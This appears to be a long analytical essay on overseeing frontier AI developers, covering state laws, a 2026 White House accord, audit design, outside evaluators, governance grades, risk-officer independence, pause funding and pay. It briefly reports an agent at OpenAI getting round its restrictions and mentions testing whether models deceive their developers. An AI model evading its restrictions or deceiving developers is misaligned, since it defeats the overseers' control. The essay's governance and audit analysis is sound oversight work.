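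Illinois has added a duty on AI developers to undergo safety audits through SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions such a duty only in Illinois, though it notes that California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. An audit duty helps a board that doubts its executives' risk ratings, because the executives can no longer refuse to pay for an outside check.

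These laws may also strengthen Caremark claims. SolarWinds' directors benefited from the fact that the company had not broken a specific law. A developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks California law, so directors who never asked whether the company was following its framework would have a weaker defence. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on this yet.

### The White House accord

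On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

- "Robust internal controls" monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
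- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from these teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last item is the clearest instruction to a board in any of the American documents. It lets the committee hear from the auditors directly, so bad news doesn't have to come through the chief executive. But the accord doesn't give the committee the right to stop a release, and it neither sets a deadline for repairs nor defines "independent". Anthropic's safety and risk committee, which has two outside directors, seems to fit. OpenAI's fits less well because it isn't a committee of the company's own board.

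The accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it contains. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

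The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks its promises because they are public. That could work against a company that never hires an auditor, but the word "robust" is so vague that the FTC would struggle to prove a company's controls fell short. Crowell & Moring reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the federal task force that is consulting AI companies on policy. This role may make him better informed, or less keen to sue them.

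At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitment on the board has the softest wording, with each company saying only that it "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January. The auditors may start work before the standards they are meant to check exist.

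Some of this could become law. The accord says legislation may make sense "over time", and Crowell & Moring describe a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. The firm also warns that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A board can reduce the antitrust danger by setting its own risk limits and recording its reasons.

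### The missing target

The table compares these requirements with the columns of the specimen register. It leaves out Illinois, where audits would check a company's ratings but wouldn't necessarily add a column to the register.

| Register column | Delaware oversight duty | EU Code | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | Executives who own the risks | Governance practices, but no named owner | A team to check controls, but no risk owner |
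| Inherent rating | No | Risk tiers, mostly based on capabilities | Capability thresholds | Monitoring of capabilities, but no rating |
| Residual rating | No | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A summary of risk assessments | No |
| Target and date | No | No | No | No |
| Trend | No | A forecast of when models will pass the highest tier reached so far | No | No |
| Appetite | No | Criteria for acceptable risk, which the company chooses | No | No |
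| Actions | A response to serious warnings | Safeguards needed at each tier | Safeguards against catastrophic risks | Fixes for problems found |

None of the instruments in the table requires a target rating. Only the EU Code requires anything close to a stated risk appetite, and a company can comply with it without giving a probability of harm. A board could meet all of these requirements and still leave a risk rated "high" indefinitely, if the company's own criteria allowed it.

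The Code requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and to describe the safeguards each tier would need. Directors can use this estimate to set a target date for the safeguards, though the Code doesn't require them to. For example, if the company expects to reach the next tier in September 2027, they can ask for that tier's safeguards to be working by August.

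Directors can also give a target legal force themselves. California penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a company that wrote "theft risk at medium by 30 June 2027" into that document could face a penalty for missing the date. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep targets out of it. Companies can put their firm duties in one document and their ambitions in another, and OpenAI already has a separate framework for the new laws. A board that wanted to be held to its target could publish it in the legal framework along with conditions for moving the date, such as a vote by the safety committee and a written reason within 30 days. Missing the original date would then breach the framework only if the company had not met those conditions.

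## Having the register audited and graded

Even a target with legal force depends on someone reporting truthfully whether the company met it. If the head of infrastructure tells the board that only 10 people can read the model weights, the directors can't easily check. They need assurance, meaning independent checks that risk management works as the company reports. Internal auditors can provide it. Outside reviewers usually see less, and the organisations that grade AI companies see only what the companies publish or tell them.

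### Testing one entry

Auditors can't test every line of a register, so they start where the residual risk is highest. A fictional audit plan from Gomez and colleagues allows 280 days for just three audits: 100 for tests of a model's hacking abilities, 100 for the filters on its outputs and 80 for the company's response to incidents. The theft entry would be near the top of any such plan because it is still above tolerance.

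The auditors then draw the path from the cause to the harm and mark where each safeguard should interrupt it. A safeguard that appears on several paths, such as the team that responds to alarms, is worth testing early because a weakness there affects several entries. The auditors ask whether each safeguard would work if everybody followed it, and then whether everybody does. For example, a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights can be well designed and still fail because one tired engineer approves every request.

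Suppose the auditors examine the theft entry in July 2027, after the four quarterly reports in the worked example. They might make the following three findings, which are invented for illustration.

| Test | What the register said | What the auditors found | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a rating to its evidence | In March, an attempted theft had a 9% chance of success | The 9% was the plan's own forecast; nobody had yet run a simulated theft | Label untested figures as forecasts (chief information security officer, August) |
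| Check that a safeguard operates | Only 10 people can read the weights | The access list has 10 names, but 19 other engineers know the password of an automated account that can also read the weights | Replace the password and stop sharing it (head of infrastructure, within a week) |
| Compare past ratings with later events | The alarm misses 25% of attempts; directors hear within a day if two safeguards fail together | The alarm missed 3 of 14 near misses (21%). Another safeguard had failed in all three, and the directors heard about one of them after 19 days | Let security staff alert the board committee directly (risk officer, August) |

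The problem described in the first finding did no harm in the end, since the June tests put the chance at 10%. But in March the directors were treating a hoped-for figure as a measurement.

The second is worse. The plan assumed that if fewer staff had access, a thief would be less likely to control an account that defeats every safeguard, with the chance falling from 15% to 8%. If the shared password cancels that benefit, the yearly chance of theft in March was 9.5%, not 5.4%. The score would be 15 either way, so nobody reading the register would have noticed. The June tests can't show which figure is right, because 3 successes in 30 attempts are consistent with either.

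The third finding is partly good news, because the 21% miss rate in real events is close to the 25% in the tests, which supports the original estimate. But the count leaves out near misses that nobody noticed, so the alarm may be less reliable than it looks. The 19-day delay matters more, because the directors were relying on a rule that the staff had not followed.

Auditors can also test the decisions around an entry. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking the minutes for safety concerns that were still unresolved when a launch went ahead, and comparing actual releases with the limits in the risk appetite statement. They also suggest verifying cryptographically that the company released the same model it tested, since a rating of a different model would be of little use.

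Managers should see the draft report so that they can correct factual errors. If the head of infrastructure thinks the automated account is harmless, he can say so in a written response next to the finding, but he shouldn't be able to soften the finding. The auditors should send the report to the board committee themselves. They should also come back later and try the old password, because a manager's note that the problem is "closed" needs checking too.

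### Designing an internal audit team

Gomez and colleagues examine four choices that an AI company would face in setting up internal audit. The trade-offs they describe are sensible, but they are expectations based on auditing standards and practice in other industries. The researchers did not try any of the arrangements at an AI company.

A company first has to decide what to audit. Audits of the models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work. These audits can show whether staff would notice an attack on a model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

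Governance audits are the cheapest, since they consist mostly of interviews and reading minutes, and decision-making arrangements change slowly. On their own, they can also be badly misleading. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. An auditor who checked only that the register existed and that the right committee received it would have found little wrong. For the theft entry, a board should pay for a systems audit first, then use the governance audit to check whether the results reach the people who can act on them.

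Choosing between internal and external auditors involves a different compromise. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. An engineer who becomes an auditor may also end up judging a safeguard she designed, unless the company makes her wait before auditing her old team. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to learn how the company works and needs access to sensitive information. It may also go easy on the company if it hopes to sell it consulting.

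Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This arrangement needs clear rules about who is responsible for each finding, and it can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

Organizations elsewhere usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Much can change at an AI company in a year, and automated checks between audits can fill some of the gap without taking more staff time. For instance, software could compare the access logs every night with the list of people who can read the weights. It would be expensive to build and would itself need auditing. A reasonable schedule for the theft entry might be the nightly check, a full audit once a year, and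 a quick review whenever two safeguards fail together.

The hardest choice is how much confidential information to show the auditors. Auditing standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from limited assurance, which auditors give when they have seen less evidence. The table applies the paper's four kinds of information to the theft entry.

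| Information | Example | Danger if it leaks | What auditors can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Board minutes, organisation charts | Low | Who is responsible for the risk |
| Procedural | The written rule for approving access | Moderate | Whether the rule is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, records of near misses | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the rule |
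| Technical | Access logs, security settings, the weights themselves | Highest | Whether the automatic safeguards work |

Auditors of the theft entry don't need access to the weights. They could find the shared password from the logs alone, and giving them the weights would increase the number of people with access, which the company is trying to reduce. For material that is too sensitive to send out, Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms, secure workspaces with no outside network connection and no way to copy files. The company can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can look up. If it still refuses to show something important, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance on that entry, and why.

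### Letting outsiders look

Outside reviewers have already worked with several levels of access. Gomez and colleagues recount that when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic gave it written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions. METR could rate where the evidence was strong or limited, but it relied mainly on those responses and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of ability. It worked from documents, without the weights or tests of its own, so it could assess the method but not confirm the results.

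Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had more direct access to the evidence. OpenAI let it examine the hidden written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate, so Apollo did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

A compliance review checks only whether a company does what its own safety framework promises. Homewood and colleagues (2025) proposed that third parties conduct such reviews, and the four kinds of information in the table above come from their paper. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a review roughly every year but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, confined it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For the theft entry, a reviewer could confirm that the company had rated the risk and sent the rating to the board, but couldn't object that the rating was wrong. The review would still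 be useful, because missed procedures are easy to prove and a company would struggle to excuse them. It would have caught the 19-day delay but probably not the forecast presented as a measurement.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle see much more than METR or Apollo did, including problems that never reach a finished report. In May 2026 one team at OpenAI already knew that an agent had got round its restrictions, and an outsider working beside that team might have asked who else had been told. But working inside the company does not make evaluators better informed if they see only prepared summaries.

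The value of these arrangements depends heavily on the contract. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies about outside tests of their models before release, including who may publish the findings. Evaluators may publish without the company's approval, or only after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted their report. Alternatively, the company may publish its own summary or keep the findings internal. The survey also asked whether evaluators could use a model with its safety filters switched off, and whether their longest period of access was under a week or more than five weeks. A board should settle the same points for embedded evaluators before they arrive.

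The companies have promised least about publication. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, and all 12 companies scored zero. Some redactions are legitimate, such as removing a description of an unfixed hole in the security around the weights. The contract could let the company remove such details but not the evaluator's conclusion, and let the evaluator state publicly that something has been removed.

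If the executives choose the evaluator, pay its fees and decide whether to renew its contract, the evaluator has a reason to report favorably. The board committee could hold the contract instead, with a fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The committee should also be the only body able to end the contract early. The evaluator still wouldn't be fully independent, since the money comes from the company, but its income would no longer depend on executives who have a launch date to meet. The external auditors required by the White House accord need the same protection.

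### How outsiders grade the companies' governance

People without inside access have to rely on published grades. SaferAI's July 2025 assessment, which gave very low marks for risk tolerance, also covered governance. The Future of Life Institute published the scores below, except for the bottom row, which comes from the later study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Area (share of the governance grade) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
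|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making (25%) | 44% | 28% | 13% | 30% | 40% |
| Advisory and challenge (20%) | 35% | 53% | 28% | 21% | 4% |
| Audit (20%) | 50% | 38% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Oversight (20%) | 50% | 45% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Culture (10%) | 63% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 50% |
| Transparency (5%) | 72% | 53% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| **Governance, July 2025** | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |
| **Governance, later study** | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

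Each area's score is the average of between two and six criteria. "Advisory and challenge" has six, weighted equally. OpenAI scored 90% for a committee that advises management, and 75% each for tracking risks, for having people who can challenge management and for reporting risks to the board. It scored zero for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but only 10% for an advisory committee. All five companies scored zero for a central risk function.

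The later study cut OpenAI's score for people who can challenge management from 75% to 50%, noting that its leaders can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind dropped from 50% to 10% for oversight bodies outside the board, because its policy mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, though the researchers couldn't tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

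The median governance score in that study was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap is wider than for any other part of risk management, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies haven't adopted mature practices that already exist. That seems right, since AI companies could copy most of these arrangements from banks.

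The weights are somewhat questionable. In July 2025 OpenAI scored 90% on having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and Anthropic scored 25%. This criterion is half of the oversight score and therefore a tenth of the governance grade. Culture is another tenth, and Anthropic scored 51 percentage points higher than OpenAI on it. A director who cares mainly about who can stop a release can ignore the total and look only at the board committee score.

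The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead averages grades from seven academics and policy experts. They reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas, using their own weights. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai failed.

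Since the index's December 2025 edition, OpenAI's overall grade has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Anthropic's has stayed at C+. The reviewers' advice is more useful to a board than the grades. They want OpenAI to stop its leaders overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and they want Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audit. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

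### What the grades leave out

A low grade can reflect poor governance, secrecy or a dispute about the index, so a company could keep an excellent register, audit it every quarter and get no credit for it. The institute told companies in its 2025 survey not to share confidential information because it planned to publish all the answers. In its typed answers, Anthropic mostly referred readers to documents it had already published. Four companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, didn't answer the 2026 survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

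A grader can just as easily make the opposite error and credit a written commitment without evidence that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card). OpenAI's 90% score for its board committee was a fair reading of its policy, but it didn't show whether a warning from an internal evaluation would reach that committee.

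Defenders of these grades reply that outsiders can enforce only public commitments. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies should document, and they see the resulting legal exposure as part of the purpose. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but not for abandoning a private rule. Publication also lets people notice when a company weakens a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from pledges to pause. The reviewers could do so only because the companies had published those pledges.

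This is a good reply on behalf of regulators and the public, but a weak one for directors, who can read the private register and send auditors to test it. A board that cites a B for governance as proof that its ratings are sound has misunderstood what the graders examined. It would do better to ask the executives whether the practices that scored zero exist in private.

The companies could also narrow the gap without giving away secrets. Stelling and colleagues accept that third-party audits can provide accountability even where a company has made no firm public commitment. Each year, a board could publish which entries the auditors had examined, whether they gave reasonable or limited assurance on each, and how many of their findings were overdue. A regulator who read "theft of weights: limited assurance, one finding overdue" would know what to ask next, and a foreign intelligence service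 would learn very little from it.

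## Protecting the people who challenge executives

An audit finding or a "high" rating delays a launch only if somebody presses the point with executives who want to go ahead, and that person will usually look wrong afterwards. In the worked example, the chance of theft in January 2027 is 10.5% a year, or less than 3% a quarter. Suppose the risk officer persuades the executives to keep the new model in offline storage until the end of March, and this removes the danger completely. In about 97 of 100 such quarters, nobody would have stolen the weights anyway. The company would see $1.8 billion of lost or postponed sales and no evidence that the delay had prevented a theft.

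Banks had the same problem before 2008. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) notes that banks were then earning around 30% a year on their shareholders' money. A risk officer who limited her bank's risk-taking would have reduced its returns below those of less careful rivals. Investors who had welcomed her appointment might then have sold their shares.

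### How commercial pressure wears challenge down

Pay is the most personal of these pressures. Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading in November 2026 at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A risk officer with a hypothetical 100,000 shares would have had $9.7 million in stock. If she delayed a launch and the price fell by a tenth, she would lose nearly $1 million, and her colleagues' shares would lose a tenth of their value too.

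Computing contracts add pressure, whatever the character of the people involved. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, as News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports. Where it can't cancel a contract, it pays whether or not it uses the computers. The company has to find that money, even though a bill it owes either way is, strictly speaking, no reason to launch a dangerous model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that revenue must grow to hundreds of billions a year to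 recoup the spending.

The terms of these contracts therefore affect safety. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) contrasts a SpaceX deal that Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice with a $110 billion Amazon deal that lasts until 2036. A board that wants to be able to slow down should probably be willing to pay more for contracts it can end at short notice, like the SpaceX deal.

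Similarly, once the sales team has promised a model for January, anyone who asks for more tests is also asking the company to break that promise. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI executives answered a security warning by citing the release schedule, which suggests how such a request might be received. Sales staff could instead promise delivery after the model passes its safety review and give January as an estimate.

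Fear of rivals is harder to deal with because it can make any delay look fatal. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core business plan is for AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. A director who believes that will see a three-month delay as extremely damaging, whatever its effect on the accounts.

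Finally, executives can replace whoever objects, but they rarely need to. They can give that person a smaller bonus or ask somebody more agreeable to rate the next model. Most people will expect this and soften their ratings without being asked. If the risk officer's ratings have matched the risk owner's for two years, a director should find out why.

### An independent risk officer

The obvious remedy is to give the risk officer more standing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether this goes with safer banks. They studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007, and scored each one every year on six facts:

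- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

A statistical method combined the six into one index, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights. They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The mean tail risk was 4.7%.

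Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical model. For a bank with an average bad-day loss of 4.7%, that would mean a loss of 4.1% to 4.4% instead. The difference is modest, and it concerns share prices rather than how close a bank is to collapse.

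Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. At first they also seemed to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but this result disappeared once the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. This is a problem for the findings, because a strong risk officer should have kept the bank out of such securities.

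The link may also not be causal, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that their attitude to risk was fixed. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed attitude, and the link with tail risk remained. But this comparison wouldn't remove the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a bank becomes more cautious and cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

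The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test by requiring listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. One comparison gave weak evidence that risk rose after banks appointed a chief risk officer.

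Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention one possible reason, "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks once somebody else is in charge of safety. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin had used it to explain their finding that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the post existed, and couldn't tell from public documents whether the officer was competent or really reported to the committee. An AI company that creates the title to satisfy a regulator, then pays and consults the holder like a middle manager, should expect the result that Balasubramanyan and colleagues found.

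Reporting lines are one part of a risk officer's standing, but the evidence on them is thin. Aebi and colleagues examined American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a risk committee, or a risk officer on the executive board, made no significant difference among the 372 banks they studied. Among the 85 banks for which they had details of reporting lines, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. But only seven banks had the first arrangement and six had the second, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The reporting lines were already in place in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them, but something else about those seven banks may explain both their reporting lines and their returns.

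In some of the same study's tests, banks with more independent directors had worse returns in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that looked profitable at the time. Relying on independent directors alone is therefore risky for an AI company, because they can want the same launch as the executives.

The case for letting an AI company's risk officer report to a board committee therefore rests more on common sense than on proof. But doing so takes very little money or effort, and no bank study gives a good reason to have the officer report only to the chief executive.

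### Limits that executives cannot move

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 set off the worst of the financial crisis, had a firm-wide risk limit. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman raised this limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. For several months in 2007 it also left a very large property investment out of the calculation. Including it would have shown that the firm was already over its limit. Valukas nevertheless thought that the executives' decisions about risk were within the range of business judgement and gave no good grounds for suing them, so the law didn't enforce the limit either.

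Silicon Valley Bank kept its limit on interest-rate risk but changed how it measured the risk. The bank held long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank began assuming that depositors would keep their money there longer, which lowered the measured risk even though the bonds and deposits were the same. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The review also criticized the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had seen many of the weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them.

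The score for the theft entry can be manipulated in the same way. If the security team assumed that the three safeguards fail independently, the score would immediately drop from 15 to 10 with no change to the company's security. A board that controls only changes to the tolerance would have to accept the lower score.

Risk limits and the methods for measuring risk need protection too. Only the board committee should be able to raise a limit, and the risk owner should need the risk officer's agreement to change how the company measures a risk. After a change of method, the register should show the rating under both the old and new methods for at least two quarters. While the company is in breach, nobody should be able to loosen a limit or its measurement except through a recorded decision to accept the risk until a stated date. Some changes of method will be real improvements, but waiting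 a quarter for the committee to review them does little harm.

Failed banks are a biased sample, because banks that raise their limits and prosper don't get long inquiries. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened, also covers ordinary banks. It found that board-level risk appetite practices were associated with better performance and strongly associated with tail risk. As with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, these associations could partly reflect better management in general.

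### Money to sustain a delay

Sharma proposes that boards test their safety promises by checking for authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. He wants the company to specify what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts. Without a restart condition, executives can end the pause when they lose patience. He also proposes that any bypass be reported promptly to the responsible board committee and that the company be required to plan a correction.

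The second part is the chief financial officer's 90-day exercise, which Sharma calls a stress test. It is meant to show whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Sharma doesn't claim that every pause should last 90 days.

Outsiders can attempt a rough version for Anthropic. In October 2026 investors heard that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin was 11% (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, 2026). An amended filing in November put revenue slightly higher but showed an operating loss of $567 million (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The adjusted profit and the reported loss differ by about $2.4 billion because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs, presumably in large part share-based pay. The table assumes that a delay costs the company 20% of a quarter's revenue and saves it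 nothing.

| | October figures | Amended filing |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $16.8 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Costs | $15.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Result without a delay | $1.8 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |
| Revenue after losing 20% | $13.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Result with a delay | $1.5 billion loss | $4.0 billion loss |
| Loss as a share of $132 billion | 1.1% | 3.0% |

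The $132 billion is Anthropic's cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Its share sale and private placements then raised more than $107 billion. About $2 billion of that was for the founders' shares, leaving the company roughly $105 billion before fees. On either set of figures, the delay itself costs about $3.4 billion, which Anthropic could pay many times over.

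The sum leaves out several things, and the largest is growth. Suppose that revenue would otherwise rise by 20% a quarter (an invented rate, less than half the rise between the second and third quarters) and that the delay postpones all of this growth by three months. Over the next four quarters the company would take in

20.4 + 24.4 + 29.3 + 35.2 = $109.3 billion

without the delay, and

17.0 + 20.4 + 24.4 + 29.3 = $91.1 billion

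with it. The cost is now about $18 billion, more than five times the first estimate. This is still less than 8% of the company's cash after the share sale, but a chief executive would feel it.

Computing bills are rising at the same time. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so computing cost it about $10 billion. The $70 billion due within 12 months averages $17.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its third-quarter revenue. A company can afford one delayed quarter on those terms but might not afford three in a row, and its lenders and shareholders would start asking questions well before that.

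Customers may not come back either. Five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. A rival that won all five would take more than $4 billion in revenue a quarter, which it could spend on its next model.

Some omissions make the delay look more expensive than it would be. Commissions to sales partners would fall along with sales. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its computers as a single pool and that demand has consistently exceeded supply, so machines reserved for the delayed model could serve customers waiting for older models. A launch that goes badly wrong may also cost far more than a launch in April.

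Nothing here suggests that Anthropic couldn't afford a 90-day delay. An executive who tells the board that such a delay would threaten the company should have to show the calculation. The result could be very different for a developer with a few months' cash, and it would be better for that developer to know this before signing its computing contracts.

A board could go further and set aside money for delays, which executives couldn't spend on more computers. For Anthropic, $20 billion would cover the growth example above. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Zvi reads the prospectus as more guarded. On his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A reserve that only the safety committee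 could release would make Amodei's promise much easier to believe.

### Pay

The evidence is mixed on whether bankers' bonuses caused the 2008 crisis, as many people claimed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' incentives were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Stock options didn't hurt performance. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, so many lost fortunes, which suggests they believed in what they were doing.

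Aebi and colleagues cite a less flattering study by Bebchuk and co-authors, which found that the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another failed investment bank, took out large amounts of performance pay between 2000 and 2008, and that nobody recovered the bonuses after the collapse. Both accounts can be true, since executives could lose a fortune and still keep the pay they had already taken out.

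For catastrophic risk, the finding about shareholders matters more, because paying AI executives in shares makes them care about losses to the company but gives them no extra reason to care about harm to strangers. The risk officer's pay is easier to fix. Her bonus shouldn't depend on launches or revenue, and she should receive more cash and fewer shares than her colleagues.

Tying executives' bonuses to the register could encourage them to understate risks. If the chief information security officer earns $500,000 for lowering the theft rating from 15 to 10, he has a strong reason to report a 10 even if the risk hasn't fallen. Bonuses would be safer if they depended on things that are hard to fake, such as an outside team's results or how quickly the company reported its near misses. The board could also hold back part of each bonus for several years and cancel it if auditors find that somebody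 misled the directors.

Silicon Valley Bank did none of this. According to the Federal Reserve's review, its senior managers' pay through 2022 depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no risk measures included. Among AI developers, Microsoft said in May 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with security plans and milestones, after a government review had criticised its security. This is close to what the theft entry needs, although milestones measure work completed rather than the remaining risk. There is no good evidence yet on whether the policy has made anything harder to steal.

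### Written overrides

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA staff objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' original written advice, or that the engineers still objected after their managers reversed it.

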